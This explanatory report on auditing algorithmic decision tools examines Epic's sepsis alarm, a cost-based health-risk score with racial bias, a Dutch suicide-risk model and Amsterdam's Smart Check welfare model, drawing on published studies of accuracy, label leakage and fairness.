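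The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis, and here Epic had a better case. MedCity News (2021) reports that Epic had identified sepsis from hospital billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare, the public insurer. One of them accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but called billing codes alone an imprecise definition. Singh objected that the model had learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although "we know that clinicians miss sepsis".

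The definition of sepsis can affect a model's measured performance. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts. They identified 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases of sepsis, and the AUC of Epic's revised model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. That 0.09 range is smaller than the gap between 0.63 and even the lowest of Epic's original figures, so definitions may explain only part of the discrepancy, though the original model could be more or less sensitive to them than the revised one.

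Researchers test sepsis models against diagnoses and onset times that are partly a matter of convention. Doctors can disagree about whether a patient had sepsis, and even more about when it started. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time given by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Most evaluations count an alert two hours before that onset as an early warning, but many of these clinicians would already have wanted to start treatment.

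### Scores that follow the doctors

Kamran and colleagues found a more serious problem with timing. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 9:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 9:20 the antibiotic order raises the model's score above the threshold, triggering an alert. At 10:00 a laboratory result completes the formal criteria for sepsis. An auditor who compares the alert with the formal onset will credit the model with 40 minutes' warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis 20 minutes before the alert. Researchers call this label leakage, because the model's inputs include information about the answer it is supposed to predict.

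Kamran and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They calculated the original model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. They inferred that doctors suspected sepsis from orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen.

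| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks good in the first row because many of those scores came after the patient developed sepsis. In the last row, which covers the period when a warning would be most useful, it did no better than guessing. In about 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered at least one of the listed tests or treatments before the patient met the formal criteria, so the usual way of testing credits the model with much of the doctors' work.

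Part of the drop occurs because sepsis is harder to predict earlier, when the record contains less information. At the first sign of suspicion, a typical patient with sepsis had 22 orders on file, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger fall suggests that Epic's model also relied on what doctors had done.

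The tests showed that the original model performed badly at Michigan, but not exactly why. Kamran and colleagues suspect its use of antibiotics as an input. Wong and colleagues list that as one possible cause, along with the billing codes and poor transfer between hospitals. The weights of a logistic regression would show how much an antibiotic order adds to a patient's total, but not how often such an order preceded the alert, which depends on the patients. The researchers also needed to know something about the model to design the test, since an auditor who did not know it used antibiotics would have had less reason to check the timing.

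### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3. Its spokesperson called this the best definition for the new model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it, which makes it harder to interpret than the old formula. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients' data.

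In 2025, Currey and Tarabichi, at MetroHealth in Cleveland, published an evaluation covering about 35,000 emergency department visits. The new version had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the old one. Wong and colleagues then compared both versions on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The new version did better at every site and every threshold, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, while the old one's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

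They also checked for the timing problem by counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also conclude that the new version does not lose accuracy before treatment, and their results mostly support this. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although a measure of precision rose. At Michigan, a lactate test was the most common first sign that doctors suspected sepsis. The revision seems to have reduced the timing problem considerably, but not eliminated it everywhere.

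False alarms remain common. In the study by Wong and colleagues, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis at thresholds that caught 60% of the sepsis cases. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. At Michigan, those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest amounts to 42% of the total.

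Counting patients rather than alerts understates the burden on staff, because the model may raise several alerts for one patient. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. When they judged each hospitalisation by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they judged predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and false alerts rose to 24 for every true one.

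Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeated alerts for a period after the first, such as eight hours. This reduces interruptions, but Tuttle and colleagues found that it lowered the hour-by-hour AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm can suppress a later, correct one. A model with a good AUC can therefore perform much worse once a hospital silences repeated alerts.

The old model remained in use even after better evidence became available. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version. Four years after the Michigan test, more than 100 organisations still used the original.

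### Other hospitals and later years

A result from one hospital is a poor guide to the next. Researchers from three universities examined the original model in nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters. It did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The new version also varies, as the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues show:

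| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues think sepsis already present when patients arrive at the emergency department may be easier for the model to predict than sepsis that develops on a ward, which is often more complicated.

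MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but a larger share of Oregon's alerts are correct because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth. Out of 10,000 encounters at MetroHealth, about 180 involve sepsis. The model catches 108 of them and wrongly flags about 4% of the other 9,820, or 393. In Oregon the model wrongly flags about 1,120 patients, but it also catches 384 cases. A hospital therefore cannot infer its share of false alarms from an AUC, even one measured on its own patients, without knowing how common sepsis is.

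All four health systems had retrained the model on their own past patients. As with the lender's two branches, each site therefore has a different model, so an evaluation at Emory doesn't test the one that runs in Oregon. Retraining may well improve accuracy, but it also increases the need to test the model at each site.

Accuracy can also drift over time. An analysis by the news outlet STAT, cited by Mayo Clinic Platform, found that the original algorithm's predictive value had dropped significantly. Dutta and colleagues checked the new version week by week and found no such decline, but their study lasted less than six months. The number of alerts can change even if the model still ranks patients as well as before. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the original model separated patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19, but the number of alerts differed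 greatly between the two groups.

Using the alarm also makes it harder to test. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, so a patient may meet the definition partly because of the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, though the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably when the new version came into use. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model with its scores hidden from staff.

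The same definition misses patients whose sepsis nobody ever treats, so an alert for one of them counts as a false alarm. These are the patients an alarm could help most. Finding them would require doctors to review records by hand, including those of patients whom nobody suspected of having an infection.

### Whether alerts help patients

An accurate alarm helps only if staff respond to it and their response benefits patients. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's sepsis model had improved patients' outcomes. Cull and colleagues reported in 2023, from a before-and-after comparison of the model's original version, that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts.

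Dutta and colleagues think that study could be seriously biased, because it identified sepsis from billing codes and the alerts may have led doctors to record milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 sepsis patients die in the year before the alerts. The next year, 20 of another 100 equally sick patients die, but doctors also record sepsis in 50 patients with milder cases, one of whom dies. Mortality falls from 20% to 14%, and the odds of death fall by about a third, even though the alerts saved no one.

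Randomised trials avoid this bias by comparing similar patients over the same period. MetroHealth ran one in its emergency department, where the alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, and reported that patients received antibiotics sooner. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* presents the trial as evidence of better care. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the model, by Burgin and colleagues, that found no improvement in time to antibiotics. Pharmacists' involvement may explain some of the difference. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review, argues that an alarm's value depends not only on how well the model predicts but also on who receives the alert and what they do next.

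Faster antibiotics are not always a benefit either, since most patients the model flags do not have sepsis and may receive drugs they don't need. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* finds that the evidence on mortality for sepsis alarms in general comes from non-randomised studies. One study of a rival system reported 18.7% lower mortality among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. But staff may respond faster to patients who are obviously ill, or on shifts with more nurses, and both affect survival. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues tried to measure whether Epic's revised model saves lives, and both call for studies that would.

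## A health-risk score: checking what the model was trained to predict

Epic's first sepsis model performed its intended task badly. A model can also perform its task well and still lead hospitals to neglect patients, if the task is the wrong one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Science*, October 2019), examined a commercial score that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted how much each patient would cost, but buyers treated it as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

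### A score for choosing patients

High-risk care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems want to enrol the patients who will benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict, because nobody sees how the same patient would have done without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and buy software to rank patients by future need. By industry estimates, this kind of software scores about 200 million Americans a year.

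Health records have no entry for "need", but insurance claims record costs, and sicker people usually cost more to treat. Cost therefore serves as a proxy target, a measurable quantity that developers train a model to predict in place of the one they care about. The researchers did not name the product, but Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* identifies it as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth Group. It uses one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. Its developers deliberately excluded race from these inputs.

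The hospital in the study automatically put patients forward for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th, their doctor received background information and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. They asked whether patients with the same score went on to have the same outcomes regardless of race. For a score R and an outcome Y, this means checking whether

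E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white],

where E stands for the average. The answer depends on the choice of Y.

The score predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 in the following year and white patients had costs of $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The score did badly when judged against illness. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, such as diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure, while white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, among patients with the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, less well-controlled diabetes and more severe kidney failure and anaemia.

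Both results can hold because American healthcare spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the gap was $1,801 a year. The researchers suggest several reasons. Even insured people may lack transport to a clinic or time off work, Black patients trust the health system less, and doctors may treat them differently.

Suppose Anne has two chronic illnesses and sees a specialist for each, at $4,000 a year per illness. Ben has four, but he lives far from a clinic and gets only $2,000 of treatment a year for each. Each patient's care costs $8,000 a year. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives them the same score, although Ben is twice as ill by this count. If the programme admits patients with predicted costs of at least $10,000, Anne will qualify with a third illness, but Ben will need a fifth. Making the cost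 predictions more accurate would not help Ben, because they are already correct.

Counting who was selected would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold but only about 12% of the sample, so they might have seemed well represented. But they were much sicker on average, with 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients, so 17.7% was too low for their level of illness.

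To measure the shortfall, the researchers simulated a selection without the gap in health. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which no hospital knows when it selects patients, so the increase is not the effect of fixing the algorithm, though it is often quoted that way.

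### What the researchers could see

Like the testers of the sepsis alarm, Obermeyer and colleagues obtained their data through the hospital, which was a customer. They had the model's inputs, its scores, and each patient's later costs and health, and they knew what its developers had trained it to predict. Outsiders usually lack most of this information, so they can rarely trace a disparity to its cause. The analysis did not require reading the source code or the weights.

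The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, took no money from it, and signed no confidentiality agreement that limited what they could report. They could therefore publish their findings in full, unlike the experts who read DNA software under protective orders. The patient records had to stay private, so the researchers released their code with a synthetic dataset that imitates the records.

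People without a hospital's cooperation can study how this kind of bias arises, but they can't examine the vendor's product. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, trained their own models on a public national survey and found that the models inherited a similar bias from healthcare spending. Any vendor's cost model could plausibly have the same problem, but a vendor could reply that its product is different.

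### Why other checks would have passed the model

The model would have passed a check of its code against its specification, because it was meant to predict cost and did so. An accuracy test would have been just as reassuring. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries published a comparison of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, that judged them by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 article, argues that conventional tests of validity would also have cleared the model because cost reliably measures how much care people use, even though use differs from need when access is unequal.

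Explaining individual scores might not have helped much either. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that the usual methods would have shown how much costs mattered to the output without exposing the unequal access behind them. A doctor told that a patient's score was high because of last year's hospital bills would probably find that sensible. But the researchers needed a different kind of explanation to trace the disparity to its source. They had to know the training target, which is a basic fact about how the model works in general.

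Recognising this as a problem took knowledge from outside computing. Obermeyer is an emergency physician, Sendhil Mullainathan is an economist, and their co-authors worked in hospital medicine and health policy. Health researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients receive less care than equally ill white patients. A programmer who didn't know this could easily mistake low spending for good health.

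The team later wrote the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide to finding such problems. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes its main advice, which is to look at the variable an algorithm predicts rather than its inputs. Leaving race out of Impact Pro had not prevented the bias, because race still affected the costs the model learned to predict.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the choice to predict cost as a natural result of how institutions produce data, so it would be unfair to blame carelessness alone. Insurers need a record of every payment, but nobody has to keep a comparable record of every unmet need.

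### Choosing another target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their target. One predicted total cost, another predicted the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

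| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of patients selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected, to 26.7%. The patients selected also accounted for about 40% more of the chronic conditions and about a quarter less of the costs. The 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a new model could achieve than the simulated 46.5%, because the retrained model used only information available in advance.

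The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million of its own commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training procedure but trained it to predict an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, instead of cost alone. The difference fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

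Part of that improvement was to be expected, because the new target included health, which the test measured. The change was also still an experiment, and the manufacturer and the researchers planned to use the results in a future version of the product. The researchers were not paid for this work. They also offered other organisations free help with removing bias, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from the foundation that funded the study.

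Auditors who want to repeat this kind of check need a good measure of illness, and that measure can be biased as well. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses, so a count of diagnosed conditions may understate how ill they are. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before hospitals use it, sets three conditions for a measure of need:

- It must not depend on the training target or on the inputs used to construct that target.
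- A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need instead of use.
- It must come from outside the data that feed the model.

Laboratory results come closer to meeting these conditions than diagnosis counts, because Impact Pro's inputs included diagnoses. The study's finding is more convincing because it appeared in both measures. If no available measure meets the conditions, *RISED* advises treating the audit as informative only, without passing or failing the model on this point.

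A newer method checks for biased targets before anyone trains a full model. The 2025 article *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* applies it to the same case, using 1,024 patients and the same three candidate targets, and reports that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased target. People still have to propose a better target and collect the data for it.

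### Objections

UnitedHealth Group replied that the study had confirmed that its cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This is true, but it verifies only that the model worked as designed, and the study had questioned whether the model was fit for choosing patients. New York's financial and health regulators were not satisfied, and in a letter of 25 October 2019 they told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

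Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum, the company's health services business, called the study's conclusions "misleading", saying that health systems use much more than cost to select patients. Doctors at the hospital in the study did see other information before enrolling anyone, but this made little difference. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Picking those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores would have given 26.9%. Doctors at other hospitals may have corrected more of the bias, but a vendor can't assume that they did.

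There is also a case for predicting cost, since these programmes aim partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept this, but point out that the programmes do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent medical crises, by spending more on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost would therefore be a better target than total cost, even for a buyer who cared only about money.

More fundamentally, neither cost nor illness measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. A patient with six advanced diseases may gain less from an extra nurse than a patient with two that are just getting out of control. A score that predicts illness instead of cost still relies on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most, and only a study comparing similar patients inside and outside the programme could test that.

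Other researchers disagree with the playbook's advice to concentrate on the target. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used the data released by Obermeyer and colleagues to train a simple and a complex model to predict cost. The simple model found more high-need patients at every programme size. Ben's case suggests how this can happen. His distance from a clinic helps to predict his low costs but has little to do with how ill he is, so a model that uses it will rank him lower. When cost is the only target available, removing inputs can therefore make the selection fairer and more accurate. The released data are synthetic, so the result needs confirmation on real records.

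### Whether developers still use cost

Evidence on how far health systems have moved away from predicting cost is patchy, but it suggests that many have not. Obermeyer (2024) said in written testimony to a US Senate committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". He added that many developers still describe models that predict cost as predicting "health risks" or "health needs".

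Newer tools may still predict cost. In October 2025, *AI Helps Managed Care Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely*, in Managed Healthcare Executive, reported that AI models had identified 41% of high-cost patients, compared with 29% for traditional methods. The article presents this as progress in finding high-risk patients. But the bias in the 2019 study came from predicting cost accurately, so a model that is better at finding expensive patients may be no better at finding neglected ones.

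In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to America's public insurance for older people, the government pays insurers according to their members' predicted spending. *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025) proposes adjusting the spending targets so that the formula doesn't perpetuate past underspending on some groups, and reports that this need not make the formula's predictions worse.

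Obermeyer wants public insurance programmes to pay for an algorithm only if its developer states plainly what it predicts and it proves accurate on independent data, overall and for protected groups. Developers would not have to open the black box or reveal trade secrets. He co-founded a company that runs such tests, so he has an interest in the proposal, though the company offers them free. An honestly labelled cost model could still pass, and the buyer would have to recognise that it was the wrong tool for choosing patients. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, assigns that duty to hospital leaders and offers them a checklist to use before buying, at a time when federal requirements are narrowing.

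AI systems that write prediction code may increasingly choose the target. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write such code for healthcare, child welfare and employment. They tested for the mistake behind the asthma pattern, in which earlier treatment makes high-risk patients look safe, rather than whether the models would choose cost over illness as the target. A programme that offers extra care needs predictions of how patients would do without it, so under suitable assumptions the code should use training data only from patients who did not receive it.

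Without a hint, none of the six older models' healthcare answers did this, and only 2% of the five newer models' answers did. In 40% of the newer models' healthcare answers, the accompanying text mentioned the problem but the code did not deal with it. The newer models almost always wrote suitable code once the request described the extra care and how the hospital would use the predictions. Human analysts may not catch the mistake either. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that researchers had picked at random and told their AI assistant to favour.

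## Suicide-risk and welfare-fraud models: practitioners and affected people in the review

Researchers found the bias in the health-risk score after hospitals had adopted it. In two Dutch projects, people outside the technical team joined the review while data scientists were still building the model. Clinicians at a psychiatric institution advised on a model for predicting suicide attempts, and a council representing welfare recipients in Amsterdam advised on a model for choosing which benefit applications to investigate. The clinicians asked for the reasons behind the scores. The recipients' council wanted the city to abandon its model, even though the model's results came with reasons.

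### Predicting suicide from health records

GGzE, a mental health institution in the southern Netherlands, treats about 17,000 patients a year. Its staff are supposed to assess each patient's suicide risk with a standard questionnaire at least once a year and at critical moments such as a crisis or discharge. *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, 2026) describes GGzE's attempt to add a model that predicts whether a hospitalised patient will die by suicide or attempt it within a month. The researchers came from Tilburg University and GGzE, and learned the clinicians' views mostly through the development team.

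Two data scientists did the core work, with advice from psychologists, psychiatrists, lawyers and specialists in data governance. They used the records of 5,044 patients from the end of 2015 to August 2021, including diagnoses, past admissions, current treatment and social contacts. Like Epic's revised sepsis model, their model combines many small decision trees, using a method called extreme gradient boosting (XGBoost).

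The project's target was 70% to 90% accuracy. The team judged the model a success, but the case study gives no performance figures. An accuracy figure alone would have meant little because suicide attempts are rare. If 2 in 100 patients attempt suicide in a given month, a model that never raises an alarm is right 98% of the time. The team also showed clinicians the model's precision (the share of alarms that were right) and recall (the share of incidents it caught), which would expose such a model. The team called all these results exploratory because it planned to retrain the model before a pilot.

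Clinicians and data scientists corrected each other throughout the work. GGzE had two registers of suicide incidents with different totals, and the medical director's office explained that its own register included only severe cases. Clinicians thought even the larger total was too low. Data scientists saw the unreported cases as missing data, but clinicians pointed out that staff often can't tell whether a patient who self-harmed wanted to die or to relieve distress.

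The clinicians wanted to build the model on the questionnaire, which they considered the most promising source of predictors, but the data scientists found a recent one for only 22% of patients. Clinicians suspected that their colleagues filled it in mainly when they were already worried, so a model that relied on it might work badly for everyone else. The team decided to use information available for all patients, which meant inventing some crude measures. For example, it estimated the quality of a patient's relationship with their therapist from the number of main practitioners during the stay. A patient who had the same psychiatrist throughout would presumably score well even if the relationship was poor.

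The team also measured how negative the daily staff notes about each patient were. Notes about patients who had a suicide incident were more negative, especially the most recent notes. Using this measure makes the model more responsive to changes, but it may also repeat the sepsis alarm's timing problem, since a negative note may record a worry the clinician already has. Hummel and colleagues report no test that used only notes written before staff became concerned.

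### The clinicians ask for reasons

The data scientists wanted to find out whether they could build an accurate enough model from GGzE's records, and at first they favoured predictive power. Clinicians saw value in the result but said that good performance would not be enough. They needed to know why a patient's risk was high to trust the model, plan treatment and answer for their decisions. If the model gave two patients the same high score, one because he had started drinking again and the other because her partner had left, a psychiatrist could not tell from the score alone that they needed different help.

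The team made explainability a core requirement. It wanted the model's output to be "Not only: alarm! But also: alarm, for this reason". One member took extra training in explanation methods, and the team planned to design a dashboard with clinicians. In this project, partnership created a demand for explanation rather than a substitute for it.

The dashboard may not show clinicians what to change, which is what they wanted to know. Nobody can read an XGBoost model directly, so the dashboard will have to use post hoc explanations, whose reliability also needs testing. Even a faithful explanation would show only which facts raised the score. Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research*, caution that such factors generally can't be read as causes. A patient with few registered contacts may get a higher score,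 but finding him more contacts wouldn't necessarily make him safer. Deciding what to change takes evidence about treatments as well as an explanation of the model.

The clinical experts had more immediate success in limiting how GGzE would use the model. Someone proposed letting it choose which patients should get the time-consuming questionnaire. The experts, including the medical director, refused because the model was unfinished and should not replace an established tool. Any patient the model missed would not have been given the questionnaire. They suggested an alert for cases where the mood of a patient's notes declines and there is no recent questionnaire, and the team agreed.

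This arrangement makes the lack of an explanation less serious. A false alarm takes some of a clinician's time, and the patient can say what is wrong in the questionnaire. An institution can therefore reduce its need for explanations by restricting what a score may trigger. GGzE also plans to leave every clinical decision to its staff. The model was not yet in use when the case study appeared in January 2026, so nobody knows whether the arrangement works.

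### Whether accuracy can make up for opacity

The first reason to accept an opaque suicide-risk model is that people predict suicide poorly without one. The review *Machine learning in suicide science* (2019) describes decades of predictions that were little better than chance and reports that machine learning has done considerably better. Jacobson and colleagues call accuracy vital because a prediction can lead to hospitalization or medication. London's objection to insisting on a simpler but less accurate model therefore applies here too.

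That argument depends on how much accuracy the opaque model adds. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) measured this on 25.8 million visits by about 3 million patients in seven American health systems. It compared a regression with 100 predictors with several complex models that used about 1,500. The best was an ensemble of a regression, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and a neural network. The table gives results for suicide attempts within 90 days of a visit to a mental health specialist, with a cut-off that flags about 1% of visits.

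| | Simple regression | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.848 | 0.858 |
| Attempts caught | 16.0% | 18.2% |
| Alerts that were right | 10.4% | 11.1% |

The test data included 4.6 million such visits, and a suicide attempt followed 29,910 of them. The ensemble flagged about 650 more of the visits followed by an attempt than the regression did, but also roughly 3,000 more visits in total. The gain is small enough that a health system could reasonably prefer the simpler model, consistent with Rudin's case for interpretable models. Shortreed and colleagues note that even a regression becomes complex with many predictors, though an analyst can still list what each one adds to a patient's score.

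These patients were American outpatients, so the result doesn't prove that a simple model would have done as well at GGzE, which had far fewer patients and used written notes. But the GGzE team could have made the same comparison. Hummel and colleagues write that the complex model predicted better, but they don't say by how much. Clinicians would need to know that to decide whether the improvement was worth the loss of clarity.

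In the American results, about nine in ten visits flagged by the best model were not followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days, and the model missed more than four-fifths of attempts at this cut-off. That accuracy may justify offering someone a conversation, but not admitting them to hospital against their will.

A panel of Dutch experts was stricter about XGBoost in welfare. The non-profit group Algorithm Audit convened two people from ombudsman's offices, an alderman (a member of a city's executive) and two academics to consider a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to select welfare recipients for re-examination. In its non-binding advice, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), the panel accepted such profiling only under strict conditions. It wanted the selection to be explainable at every stage of the decision and considered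 XGBoost too complex for that. It also set higher requirements for re-examinations that treat people as suspects than for those that help them correct mistakes. An investigator may visit a welfare recipient who is selected, whereas a patient flagged by GGzE's model receives a questionnaire.

### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam had chosen a model that people could read. It began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a scandal broke over a national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The fullest account of Smart Check is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

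When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to make that decision instead, so that investigators would look into fewer applications but find errors in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city also aimed to keep people out of debt, since recipients must repay any money they weren't entitled to. The city forecast that the model would spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million.

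Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a kind of model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. A caseworker could see how much an applicant's assets or number of addresses had contributed to the score. The model used 15 inputs and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. One employee would check the flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide, so a flag didn't automatically lead to rejection.

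The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. It also consulted the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, the project team showed the council the model's purpose, data, inputs and bias analysis at the end of 2021 and answered its questions.

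In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It objected to details such as the use of birth year, which it considered discriminatory, and to the city having such a model at all. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. The city removed age and several other inputs but carried on.

Making the inputs public let people with no technical training object to one and get it removed. Their main objection did not depend on how the model worked, so explaining the model could not have answered it. Such panels do not always agree on details; the experts who reviewed Rotterdam's model, for example, listed age among the acceptable inputs.

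### Fairness by different measures

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
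| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Applicants flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants in the third row and against non-Dutch applicants in the others. This can happen because the two groups differ in the share of applications that warranted investigation. Dividing the second row by the fourth shows that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate.

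The city decided to equalise the second row, so that wrongful investigations would fall evenly on each group. That choice is defensible, but it leaves innocent applicants with unequal chances of being flagged. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had about a 34% chance of being flagged (13.7/40.3), compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant. Choosing between these consequences is a political decision, even though a statistician can calculate them.

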